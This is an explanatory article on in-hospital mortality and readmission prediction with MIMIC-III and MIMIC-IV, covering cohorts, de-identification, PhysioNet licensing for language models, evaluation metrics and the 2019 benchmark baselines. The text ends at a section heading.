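# In-hospital mortality and readmission prediction on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV as benchmarks for clinical language models

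## The MIMIC databases, the two prediction tasks and the models tested on them

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) are databases of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers anywhere can obtain the de-identified records after taking a course and signing a data use agreement, so the databases are often used to test software that predicts patient outcomes. Two especially common tasks are predicting whether a patient will die in hospital and whether a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. Research groups use both to compare clinical language models (language models applied to medical records) with each other and with older statistical methods. Neither task has one agreed definition, so two papers that report a score for "in-hospital mortality on MIMIC" may have tested their models on different patients, used different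 parts of the record, and made predictions at different points in the stay.

### Two databases from one hospital

The hospital collects the data during routine care, and the Laboratory for Computational Physiology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turns them into a research database. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) traces the series back to a first MIMIC with bedside waveforms from just over 90 patients. MIMIC-II came out in 2010 and MIMIC-III in 2015. The current version of MIMIC-III, 1.4, was released in September 2016 and covers 2001 to 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*). MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, and its current version, 3.1, runs to 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Because the two databases overlap from 2008 to 2012, the same person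 can appear in both under different identifiers.

According to the project's documentation, MIMIC-III's patients table has 46,520 rows, its admissions table 58,976 and its ICU stays table 61,532.

| | MIMIC-III v1.4 | MIMIC-IV v3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 |
| Who is in it | intensive care patients, including newborns | adults who came to the emergency department or an ICU |
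| Patients | 46,520 | 364,627, of whom 223,452 had an admission |
| Admissions | 58,976 | 546,028 |
| ICU stays | 61,532 | 94,458 |
| Notes | 2,083,180, of 15 types | separate release, two types |

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV differ in which patients they include, and this matters more than their difference in size. Everyone in MIMIC-III was ill enough for intensive care, apart from newborns, whom most studies leave out. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) count 38,597 patients aged 16 or over, with 49,785 admissions, 11.5% of which ended in death. MIMIC-IV also includes patients who went from the emergency department to an ordinary ward. In version 2.2, by Johnson and colleagues' count, only 2.1% of all admissions ended in death, against 11.6% of ICU stays. A model tested on every MIMIC-IV admission therefore has to predict an event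 more than five times rarer than it would be among MIMIC-III adults.

A patient may have several admissions, and an admission may include one or more ICU stays (or, in MIMIC-IV, none). Admissions and ICU stays contain events, which are single entries such as a heart-rate reading, a laboratory result or a drug dose, nearly always timestamped. Identifiers for the patient, the admission and the ICU stay link the tables. An adult admission in MIMIC-III has on average 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. Diagnoses are stored for each admission as ICD codes, the standard codes that trained coders assign from the signed notes after discharge.

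The two databases also define an ICU stay differently. MIMIC-III assigns one stay identifier to all ICU admissions within 24 hours of each other. MIMIC-IV merges only consecutive transfers between ICU beds, and Johnson and colleagues leave it to the investigator to decide whether to combine separated stays. If a patient moves to an ordinary ward at noon and returns to intensive care by midnight, MIMIC-III records one ICU stay and MIMIC-IV records two, so a study that counts returns to the ICU finds a readmission only in MIMIC-IV.

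Notes are also linked to admissions. The MIMIC-III notes table has just over two million rows, and an appendix to *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification* (2025) breaks them down by type: about half are nursing notes, 522,279 are radiology reports, 209,051 are electrocardiogram reports, 141,624 are physician notes, 59,652 are discharge summaries and 98, the smallest group, are consultation notes. Discharge summaries, which recount a whole admission at or after its end, are a small share of the notes, but most admissions have one. After dropping patients under 18 and invalid records, *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* (2020) found that 96.7% of admissions had a discharge summary and that these summaries were more than eight times as long as nursing notes.

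The main release of MIMIC-IV contains no clinical notes. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) published them separately in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, a collection of 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports that researchers link to the main tables through patient and admission identifiers. There are probably two reasons for the split. MIMIC-IV is divided into modules, each grouping data of one origin, so that emergency, imaging and text data can be added one module at a time. Free text is also harder to de-identify than tables, because a name can appear anywhere in a sentence rather than in a known column. Johnson and colleagues call the cost and complexity of de-identification the major barrier to sharing clinical text.

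The split affects work on language models in two ways. The notes collection dates from January 2023, a year and a half before MIMIC-IV added the stays from 2020 to 2022, so studies of text generally use the older, smaller set of admissions. More importantly, a model can be tested on MIMIC-III for predicting death from what nurses and doctors wrote during the first two days, but the only notes MIMIC-IV has from that period are radiology reports. Its discharge summaries are written when the outcome is already known.

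### The two forecasts and their uses

*In-hospital mortality prediction* uses the records of an admission to predict whether the patient will die before leaving the hospital. *Readmission prediction* uses the records of an admission that is ending to predict whether the patient will return within a set time, usually 30 days. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark comparing language models with conventional ones, defines both tasks in similar terms.

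A hospital might use an early mortality forecast to decide who needs closer watching, or when to talk with a family about the aims of treatment. It might also add up the forecasts for a whole unit to check whether more patients die there than expected given their condition on arrival. It makes the readmission forecast as the patient is about to go home, and can respond with a home visit, an early clinic appointment or another day in hospital. A hospital with ten home visits to give out only needs to know which ten patients are at most risk, but a doctor who tells a family that the chance of survival is one in five needs that probability to be accurate.

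### From severity scores to language models

Severity scores are the oldest prediction tools and are simple enough to calculate by hand. The Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS), for example, gives points for age and for each abnormal measurement, and a formula converts the total into a risk of death. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019) compared such scores with trained models on MIMIC-III in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*. The scores used the first 24 hours of the ICU stay and the models used the first 48, which favours the models.

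Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a sum s, and converts s to a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training picks the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Harutyunyan and colleagues used summaries of 17 variables as inputs, including blood pressure, oxygen saturation, temperature, blood glucose and the parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside measure of consciousness.

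Unlike a weighted sum on its own, boosted trees can express that low blood pressure means something different in a patient with a fever than in one without. They build a long series of small decision trees, each making a few yes-or-no splits on the inputs, and fit each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. XGBoost is the usual implementation, and its inputs vary considerably between studies. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (EHR stands for electronic health record), Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) gave XGBoost only the number of times each code occurred before the prediction, without measured values or order in time. A normal blood test therefore counted the same as a dangerously abnormal one. This restriction came from the study's design, since XGBoost can use numerical values.

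Recurrent networks process the events of a stay in order, hour by hour in many studies, and at each step combine the new measurements with a running summary of everything before. The most common type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). In Harutyunyan and colleagues' benchmark, the LSTMs scored higher than the linear models on all four tasks, but for in-hospital mortality, three of the six LSTM variants did not beat logistic regression by a statistically significant margin.

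Encoder models added clinical notes to the inputs. BERT, released in 2018, and its medical variants turn text into vectors, lists of numbers that represent some of its meaning, and a small classifier learns to predict the outcome from them. ClinicalBERT, for example, was pretrained on MIMIC-III notes. Researchers can freeze the encoder and train only the classifier, or they can fine-tune the encoder by continuing to train its weights on labelled cases. On MIMIC-IV notes, Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised plain BERT's AUROC for mortality prediction (a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance) from 0.70 to 0.81. GatorTron, a larger encoder pretrained on medical text, rose from 0.89 to 0.91, a gain well within that test's margin of error.

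BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text, and a discharge summary can easily be longer. Clinical-Longformer accepts up to 4,096 tokens and BioClinical ModernBERT up to 8,192. The alternative is to split the text into overlapping windows, encode each one and pool the results. In *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification*, BERT with windows outperformed a Longformer (AUROC 0.96 versus 0.92), but the task was matching notes to patients rather than predicting outcomes.

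Generative models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Mistral-7B produce text one token at a time, and there are several ways to get a prediction from them. In zero-shot prompting, the researcher supplies the record and an instruction, with no labelled examples or further training. Zhu and colleagues had the models write out a prediction and encouraged written reasoning as well. Gupta and colleagues instead took the model's internal scores for the two permitted answers, 0 and 1, and rescaled them to a number between 0 and 1, which gives a finer ranking than a yes or no.

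A generative model can also be fine-tuned in more than one way. Researchers can keep the prompt and train the model on labelled cases to make the correct answer more likely, or they can drop the written answer and attach a classifier, much as they would with an encoder. Gupta and colleagues' own method, tEHR, uses a classifier. It first continues the model's next-token training on unlabelled patient histories. Then, for each task, it cuts the history off at the prediction time, adds a marker at the end, and passes the model's internal vector for that marker to a linear classifier. Both steps use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A. The layer then computes (W + cBA)x instead of Wx, where c is a fixed constant.

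Mistral-7B's performance in predicting in-hospital death at admission depended heavily on how it was used. It reached an AUROC of 0.627 with zero-shot prompting, 0.786 after fine-tuning on the prompt, and 0.932 as part of tEHR. Only the tEHR version beat XGBoost, which reached 0.868 using counts of codes alone.

### How a table becomes text

Most of a MIMIC record is structured data, and a language model needs text. Take an invented patient in the first hours of an ICU stay:

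| Hour | Heart rate | Systolic blood pressure | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 118 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 104 | 102 | – |
| 6 | 121 | 86 | 4.6 |

Zhu and colleagues write out the table column by column, adding each measurement's unit and normal range. The result looks something like "Heart rate (beats per minute, normal 60–100): 88, 104, 121. Systolic blood pressure (mmHg, normal 90–120): 118, 102, 86. Lactate (mmol/L, normal below 2): 1.9, not measured, 4.6." This makes the trend in each variable easy to follow, and the model does not have to rely on its training for the normal ranges.

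Gupta and colleagues convert the data to text row by row. They replace every code with its official description, round values to one decimal place and write out the time between events: "Heart rate 88.0. Systolic blood pressure 118.0. Lactate 1.9. 2 hours. Heart rate 104.0". This format can represent diagnoses, drugs and transfers as easily as measurements, but it is long because each event takes several tokens. When the text exceeds the limit of 16,000 tokens, the oldest events are dropped. An average adult admission in MIMIC-III has nearly 5,000 charted and laboratory entries and would probably not fit.

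### Scoring ten invented patients

Whatever the model, the output is normally a number between 0 and 1 for each case. The measures that papers report are different ways to compare those numbers with what happened. Here are ten invented patients, three of whom died:

| Patient | Forecast risk of death | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | died |
| B | 0.7 | survived |
| C | 0.6 | died |
| D | 0.4 | survived |
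| E | 0.3 | died |
| F | 0.2 | survived |
| G | 0.2 | survived |
| H | 0.1 | survived |
| I | 0.1 | survived |
| J | 0.1 | survived |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random patient who died has a higher score than a random patient who survived. Pairing each of the three patients who died with each of the seven who survived gives 21 pairs. A scores higher than all seven survivors, C higher than six and E higher than five, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

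**AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, gives most weight to the top of the list. Precision is the share of flagged patients who died, and recall is the share of deaths that were flagged. Precision is 1/1 at the first death on the list, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third, and the average of these, 0.76, is the usual estimate of the area. (Software that joins the points of the curve with straight lines gives 0.71 for the same ten patients.) Chance level is the share of positive cases, here 0.3, rather than 0.5, which makes AUPRC values hard to compare across tasks. Gupta and colleagues report an AUPRC for tEHR of 0.333 for hospital mortality and 0.556 for readmission. About 3% of the test admissions ended in death and about 21% led to a readmission, so the mortality figure is about twelve times chance and the readmission figure less than three times. The AUROC is also higher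 for mortality, at 0.932 compared with 0.775 for readmission.

**Accuracy** and **F1** need a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 flags patients A, B and C, two of whom died. It misses one death (E) and correctly leaves six survivors unflagged, so eight of the ten predictions are correct and accuracy is 0.8. Predicting that every patient will survive would give an accuracy of 0.7 here and about 0.98 on all MIMIC-IV admissions. F1 doesn't count the correctly unflagged survivors. It is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here because precision and recall are both 2/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 leaves accuracy at 0.8 but raises F1 to 0.75, with the same model scores.

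The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with death as 1 and survival as 0. Lower is better. Patient A contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and patient B contributes (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average over all ten patients is 0.142, compared with 0.21 if every patient were given the base rate of 0.3.

**Calibration** is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain, for a related task, that if a model is well calibrated, 10% of the patients with a forecast of 0.1 deteriorate. A frequency can only be measured over a group, so the ten patients here are split into two groups of five by forecast. The five highest forecasts average 0.58, and three of those five patients died, a rate of 0.60. The five lowest average 0.14, and none of those patients died. The expected calibration error is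 the mean gap, weighted by group size: (0.02 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.08. With ten patients this value is mostly noise, and it also depends on the number of groups.

If every forecast is halved, the order of the patients stays the same, so AUROC and AUPRC don't change. But the average forecast drops to 0.18 when 30% of the patients died, and the Brier score worsens to 0.17. At a threshold of 0.5 the model flags nobody, so F1 falls to zero. The hospital with ten home visits to give out would choose the same patients, but the family would be told a risk of death half as high as before. Real models make similar errors. On MIMIC-III, Harutyunyan and colleagues' logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk of death, which they note a simple rescaling of its outputs can correct.

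## How patient records are de-identified and who may use them

Before releasing MIMIC, its creators remove or disguise information that could directly identify a patient. Researchers then accept a licence that restricts where they may send the records. De-identification changes the input to language models, and the licence has affected which models researchers test.

### The identifiers that have to go

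The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US health privacy law, sets a standard for de-identified records. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains two ways to meet it. Under Expert Determination, a specialist judges that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Under Safe Harbor, which MIMIC follows, the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and must not know of any way to identify a patient from what remains.

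The list covers names, contact details, every geographic unit smaller than a state, identifying numbers such as Social Security and medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. It also covers every part of a date except the year, and all ages above 89. The last two matter most for prediction because nearly every model uses age and the timing of events.

Safe Harbor would allow MIMIC to publish the true year of an admission but not the month, day or hour. Years alone would not show whether a patient's blood pressure fell over three hours or three weeks. Johnson and colleagues instead keep full timestamps but shift all of a patient's dates into the future by the same random amount.

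### One invented patient, before and after

Suppose Margaret Doyle, aged 92, entered the hospital's intensive care unit in February 2011, went home after six days, came back in March and died at home in August. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover 2011, so she could appear in both.

| | Hospital record | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Margaret Doyle | random number | a different random number |
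| Age | 92 | 300 | 91 |
| Admitted | Tue 8 Feb 2011, 21:40 | Tue 31 Jan 2147, 21:40 | Sun 19 June 2163, 21:40 |
| Discharged | Mon 14 Feb 2011 | Mon 6 Feb 2147 | Sat 25 June 2163 |
| Readmitted | Sat 5 Mar 2011 | Sat 25 Feb 2147 | Thu 14 July 2163 |
| Died | 20 Aug 2011 | 12 Aug 2147 | 29 Dec 2163 |
| True period | 2011 | not given | 2011–2013 |

The date shift adds a fixed number of days, d, to every timestamp in one patient's record. The gap between events at times t₁ and t₂ stays the same, because (t₂ + d) − (t₁ + d) = t₂ − t₁. Doyle returns 19 days after discharge in all three columns, so the 30-day readmission label is the same in each. Since d is a whole number of days, the time of day doesn't change either.

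According to MIMIC's documentation, MIMIC-III also preserves the day of the week and the season, so a measurement taken on a Sunday in winter stays on a Sunday in winter. The shift d must therefore be a multiple of seven days and close to a whole number of years. Doyle's MIMIC-III shift is 49,665 days, which is exactly 7,095 weeks and eight days short of 136 years. For MIMIC-IV, Johnson and colleagues describe only a random offset in days and do not say that it preserves weekday or season, so the invented shift in the table changes both. Researchers studying whether patients admitted at weekends die more often can rely on the weekday in MIMIC-III, but would need further evidence to do so in MIMIC-IV.

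Neither database preserves the order of events across patients, because each patient's dates are shifted separately. Two people who appear in the ICU on the same night in 2147 were almost certainly not there together. A model therefore cannot learn from how full the unit was, or from an infection spreading between neighbouring beds.

The two databases also hide the ages of patients over 89 differently. MIMIC-III shifts their dates of birth so that they appear to be 300 years old at their first admission. Researchers who calculate ages without correcting for this will enter ages of about 300 into a logistic regression or include them in the text given to a language model. MIMIC-IV records the age of all these patients as 91, a plausible age that researchers may not notice is a substitute. In both databases, the recorded age no longer distinguishes a patient of 90 from one of 100.

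### Getting some of the calendar back

The MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology's *MIMIC-IV Database Release* (2020) listed an approximate year of admission among the major changes from MIMIC-III. Each patient has an anchor year on the shifted calendar and a three-year group that contains the corresponding true year. The groups run from 2008–2010 to 2020–2022.

Doyle's anchor year is 2163 and her group is 2011–2013, so anything dated 2163 in her record happened in 2011, 2012 or 2013. The same offset applies to all her dates. If she had lived to be admitted in 2165, that admission would have fallen between 2013 and 2015. The range is three years however long a patient's history is. Johnson and colleagues give only one anchor per patient to limit accidental disclosure.

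MIMIC-IV's three-year date groups are precise enough to split training and test patients approximately by date and check whether a model trained on older care still works after treatments change. They don't show which of two patients in the same group was treated first. MIMIC-III gives only a much rougher indication of date. The ICUs recorded bedside data in a system called CareVue in the earlier years and in MetaVision later, and many MIMIC-III tables show which system an entry came from.

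### Where the dates of death come from

The hospital's own records are enough to identify deaths in hospital, but deaths after discharge have to come from another source. MIMIC-III takes them from the Social Security Administration's Death Master File, a national list. Because of doubts about that file's quality, MIMIC-IV instead uses the Massachusetts registry of vital records, matched to patients by name, date of birth and social security number. If the hospital and the state both have a date of death, MIMIC-IV uses the hospital's.

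Johnson and colleagues collected these records two years after the last discharge in MIMIC-IV, which leaves time for late reports. They removed every date of death more than one year after the patient's last discharge. A missing date should therefore mean that the patient lived for at least a year after that discharge. Presumably it can also mean that the patient died in another state, or that the matching failed.

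Version 1.0 of MIMIC-IV did not include deaths outside the hospital. Version 2.0, released in June 2022, added them, which raised the number of ICU patients with a date of death from 8,223 to 23,844. Anyone who used the earlier version to study survival after discharge would have counted about two thirds of those 23,844 patients as alive.

The one-year limit on follow-up rarely causes problems for short forecasts. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether cancer patients would die within 90 days, counting from when the patient had left hospital and the discharge summary was available. They counted a patient with no recorded death as a survivor only if the year of follow-up reached day 90. This rule excluded very few people, including one in the lung cancer cohort. The limit would cause problems for a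 two-year forecast, because most patients' records would end halfway through.

### What happens to the notes

Names and places in free text need separate treatment, and here MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV look quite different. Suppose a doctor wrote this about Doyle:

`Mrs. Doyle, 92, of Quincy, transferred from Elm Street Hospital on 2/8/11 with fever.`

Software for MIMIC-III searched the notes with dictionaries and text patterns and put a labelled tag in place of each identifier. Neamatullah and Lehman (2006), in *De-Identification of Free-Text Medical Records*, document the types of tag it generates. With the labels slightly simplified, the sentence becomes:

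`Mrs. [**Last name**], [**Age over 90**], of [**Location**], transferred from [**Hospital**] on [**2147-1-31**] with fever.`

A reader can still tell what kind of information was removed. The date is false, but it can still be compared with dates in the tables, because since version 1.4 dates in the notes and tables have been shifted by the same amount.

For MIMIC-IV, Johnson and colleagues combined rules with a neural network and removed anything that either of them flagged. Exactly three underscores replace each identifier, whatever its type:

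`Mrs. ___, ___, of ___, transferred from ___ on ___ with fever.`

This version leaves less information for a model to use. If a summary dates an operation and a later infection, a reader can work out the number of days between them in MIMIC-III, but can do so in MIMIC-IV only if the same events appear in the tables. Underscores also replace identifiers in the structured data, in the comments attached to laboratory results, and some of those comments contain only underscores.

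A third option is to replace identifiers with realistic invented ones, as in PhysioNet's *Deidentified Medical Text*, a collection of 2,434 nursing notes from MIMIC-II. Such text looks much more like the other text that language models process.

### What the language model then reads

Bracketed tags and runs of underscores are uncommon in ordinary writing, and a model's tokenizer may split one MIMIC-III tag into several tokens, such as brackets, asterisks, parts of words and digits. If an encoder accepts only 512 tokens, a note full of tags leaves less room for clinical information.

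Researchers often delete everything between the brackets before training. The sentence about Doyle then reads "transferred from on with fever", which loses the usable date as well as the useless name. Replacing each tag with a plain word such as "hospital" or "doctor" would keep more of the meaning, but the underscores in MIMIC-IV don't show which word to use. Two studies of the same MIMIC-III notes can therefore give their models noticeably different text because their cleaning code differs by a line or two.

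The change of placeholder format may also matter when a model moves between databases. ClinicalBERT, for example, was pretrained on MIMIC-III notes, which contain many bracketed tags. MIMIC-IV notes have underscores instead, and notes in a working hospital would contain real names. It is unclear how much this affects mortality or readmission scores, and a fair test would change only the placeholders in the notes.

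De-identification software also removes harmless words. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* evaluated the older rule-based software, which found 96.7% of 1,779 identifiers, including all 54 full patient names. Its precision was 74.9%, so about a quarter of what it flagged did not identify anyone. A disease named after a doctor, for example, could easily be flagged by mistake. For the newer method, Johnson and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 99.9% on radiology reports, and their manual review of discharge summaries found no remaining identifiers. Sensitivity does not measure how much ordinary text was removed, however. Because the newer method removes anything that either of its components flags, it tends to delete more than either would alone.

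The largest deliberate cut was the Social History section of the discharge summaries, which covers patients' lives outside the hospital. The creators of MIMIC-IV removed it because it carried a higher risk of identifying someone and, in their view, little medical information. They say they removed the Discharge Instructions for the same reasons, but Johnson and colleagues' description of the released notes still includes "any relevant discharge instructions", so it is unclear how much of that section was removed.

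This loss matters for predicting readmission. Whether Doyle lives alone, drinks heavily or has a daughter nearby could be as useful as her last blood test for predicting whether she will return within a month. Such details sometimes survive in other sections, and the admissions table records the patient's insurance and primary language. But language models are supposed to do better by reading what the tables leave out, and some of that text is missing from MIMIC-IV. A weak readmission score on MIMIC-IV may therefore partly reflect the missing text rather than the model's ability to use it.

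### The licence

A record can still be recognisable after the 18 identifiers are removed. Someone who knew Doyle's illnesses and the gaps between her admissions might identify her, which is one reason access is restricted. PhysioNet, the online repository that distributes MIMIC, releases the files only to researchers it has credentialed, and approval for MIMIC-III takes at least a week.

PhysioNet's licence requires users not to try to identify anyone, to keep the data secure, to use them only for lawful scientific research and to report any identifier they find. Researchers who publish must also contribute their code to an open repository. Under the clause that matters most for language models, the user "will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else".

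Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), models derived from the data count as sensitive and should be shared through PhysioNet under the original agreement. A group that fine-tunes a language model on MIMIC notes should therefore not post the weights on a public site. Other groups need credentials before they can repeat the work.

### Sending records to a model on someone else's computer

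Most people use the best-known language models through a website or an application programming interface (API), both of which send the text to the model provider's servers. Submitting a MIMIC record this way shares it with a third party.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API. Researchers could instead use GPT models through Microsoft's Azure service if they opted out of human review, or they could use Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, or Anthropic's Claude.

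PhysioNet's current rules, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (24 September 2025), are more cautious. They no longer list suggested companies, and PhysioNet endorses no service. It strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must verify that the provider does not keep the data, train on them or let employees read them. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a provider can still log or cache the text internally. Researchers should not use a service if the provider's practices are unclear.

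The notice is hard to interpret because it repeats that the agreement prohibits sending data through APIs, then sets conditions for using them. The most workable reading is that a service is acceptable if it never retains or exposes the records, and that the researcher is responsible if this turns out to be wrong. The ban on training also protects the benchmark, since a model trained on the test patients' records would get an inflated score.

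Research groups disagree about which models the licence allows. In *ClinicalBench*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) interpreted the licence as prohibiting closed models such as GPT-4, and tested 22 open ones. This was stricter than PhysioNet's own advice, which had already suggested using Azure for GPT models. Their finding that language models perform worse than conventional ones is therefore based only on open models, the largest of which has about 70 billion parameters.

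For ClinicRealm, Zhu and colleagues ran OpenAI's closed models through Azure, as PhysioNet advised in 2023. They ran DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 through the developer's official API, which PhysioNet had not suggested, with human review waived. Under the 2025 rules, that waiver is only one of the conditions, and a group repeating the work would also need to establish that DeepSeek neither stores the records nor trains on them.

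DeepSeek's weights are public, so a group could avoid the problem by running the models itself, but few university groups have the hardware. Each model has 671 billion parameters and needs roughly 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. *RePrompT* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports a server with three 48-gigabyte graphics processors, or 144 gigabytes in all. The team trained its predictor around a Llama model with one billion parameters, used DeepSeek-V3 to condense the notes and included GPT-5 as a zero-shot comparison. OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, so that comparison must have involved an outside service. The paper states that it used the data under the PhysioNet agreement.

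The rules thus favour models small enough to run in a university laboratory. Zhan and colleagues used open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, the larger one compressed to save memory. Using open models also let them read the exact probability that the model gave to each permitted answer and train a separate classifier on its internal vectors, which a company's API does not normally expose. But under these rules a MIMIC comparison may leave out the strongest closed models of its time, so its claims about "language models" may apply only to the ones that the researchers felt free to test.

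## In-hospital mortality: which deaths, which patients, predicted when

Before training a model to predict death in hospital, researchers have to decide which deaths count, which patients are eligible and when the model makes its prediction. These choices affect one another because the timing of the prediction limits which patients can be included. Predicting two days after arrival in intensive care, rather than on arrival, gives the model more data about each patient but excludes those who died or recovered and left before then.

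### The 48-hour benchmark

The usual reference point is the 2019 benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues. A model receives data from the first 48 hours of an ICU stay and predicts once, at hour 48, whether the patient will die before discharge from hospital, either in the ICU or later on an ordinary ward. Six other papers had used an early release of the code for this task before the final version appeared.

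Harutyunyan and colleagues started with MIMIC-III's 61,532 ICU stays. They removed patients under 18 and every admission with more than one ICU stay or a transfer between ICUs, which left 42,276 stays by 33,798 patients. For the mortality task, they also removed stays that lasted less than 48 hours or had no recorded length, and stays without any measurements in the first 48 hours. This halved the number to 21,139. The patient died before leaving the hospital in 2,797 of those stays (13.23%).

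Most earlier risk models used only the first 12 to 24 hours. The longer, 48-hour window gives a model more time to detect changes in the patient's condition, and it matches the window in the 2012 PhysioNet prediction challenge. The rule against several ICU stays exists because a hospital death belongs to an admission, and if the admission contains two ICU stays, it is unclear which one the death should label. The rule removes this ambiguity, but a hospital could not apply it, because at hour 48 nobody knows whether the patient will return to intensive care.

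The inputs are 17 variables: heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, three blood pressures (systolic, diastolic and mean), glucose, blood pH, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, capillary refill (how fast colour returns to pressed skin), height, weight, and the Glasgow Coma Scale total and its three component scores. They do not include age or diagnoses.

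For the recurrent networks (LSTMs), Harutyunyan and colleagues arranged these values on an hourly grid. If an hour had no measurement, they carried the last one forward. If there was no earlier measurement, they filled in a normal value, such as 86 for heart rate or 7.4 for pH. A separate flag marks which values were measured. The flag can be informative, since doctors are more likely to order a blood pH for a patient they are worried about. Logistic regression cannot process the grid hour by hour, so it received six statistics for each of the 17 variables (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements) over seven stretches of the stay, such as the whole 48 hours or the last tenth, for a total of 17 × 6 × 7 = 714 inputs.

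### Severity scores and the 2019 baselines

Early severity scores, such as the Apgar score for newborns (1952) and the first SAPS (1984), use few inputs and consider single abnormal values instead of trends. Later scores became more complex. For example, the ICU score APACHE IV needs nearly twice as many variables as APACHE II.

Purushotham, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets*, give the formula that turns a SAPS-II total, S, into a probability of death, p:

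log(p / (1 − p)) = −7.7631 + 0.0737 S + 0.9971 log(1 + S)

Among the study's MIMIC-III patients, the median score was 32 for those who survived and 48 for those who died. The formula converts these scores to risks of death of 13% and 41%. The median for all patients, 33, corresponds to a risk of 14%, but only 10.5% of them died, so the formula probably overestimates risk at this hospital. Fitting new weights to the hospital's data also improved the ranking of patients by risk, raising the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82.

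Purushotham and colleagues criticised the first version of the Harutyunyan benchmark for leaving out such scores. The 2019 version includes four of them, calculated from the first 24 hours. Harutyunyan and colleagues report these results, with 95% confidence intervals for the trained models:

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| SAPS | 0.720 | 0.301 |
| APS-III | 0.750 | 0.357 |
| OASIS | 0.760 | 0.311 |
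| SAPS-II | 0.777 | 0.376 |
| Logistic regression | 0.848 (0.828–0.868) | 0.474 (0.419–0.529) |
| LSTM | 0.855 (0.835–0.873) | 0.485 (0.431–0.537) |
| LSTM with deep supervision | 0.856 (0.836–0.875) | 0.493 (0.438–0.549) |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 0.862 (0.844–0.881) | 0.515 (0.464–0.568) |
| Channel-wise LSTM with deep supervision | 0.854 (0.834–0.873) | 0.502 (0.447–0.554) |
| Multitask LSTM | 0.861 (0.842–0.878) | 0.493 (0.439–0.548) |
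| Multitask channel-wise LSTM | 0.870 (0.852–0.887) | 0.533 (0.480–0.584) |

A channel-wise LSTM processes each variable separately before combining them. Deep supervision trains the network to predict the final outcome at every hour, and a multitask network learns three other prediction tasks at the same time. The paper also reports intervals for the severity scores, but they are at most 0.001 wide. The test set has only 374 deaths, so intervals that narrow cannot measure the same uncertainty as the other intervals.

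Harutyunyan and colleagues resampled the test set with replacement 10,000 times and called one model significantly better than another if it performed better on more than 95% of the samples. For in-hospital mortality, 10 of the 21 pairwise differences among the seven trained models were significant. The multitask channel-wise LSTM was significantly better than each of the other six models, but only 4 of the 15 differences among those six were significant. In-hospital mortality was the only one of the benchmark's four tasks on which most differences were not significant, which Harutyunyan and colleagues attributed to its smaller test set.

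The best LSTM beat logistic regression on practically every resampled test set, even though their intervals in the table overlap. An unusually difficult sample of patients lowers both models' scores together, so the difference between the scores varies much less than either score does. Comparing only the intervals would therefore make the case for the LSTM look even weaker.

Besides their longer window, the trained models had another advantage over the severity scores: they had learned from patients at the same hospital.

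These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *LLM4EHR* (Li, Capstick and colleagues, 2026), a clinical language model encodes summaries of drug orders and other events, and the encodings guide the training of a separate network that reads the measurements. On a 48-hour task in MIMIC-IV, the method reached an AUROC of 0.870, the same as the best LSTM in 2019. The equal scores don't rule out progress since then, because Li and colleagues used a different database, 32 variables instead of 17, and a cohort in which 15.4% of patients died. Their logistic regression scored 0.824, below the 0.848 that logistic regression reached in 2019, so their patients may have been harder to rank by risk.

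### What changes when the patients change

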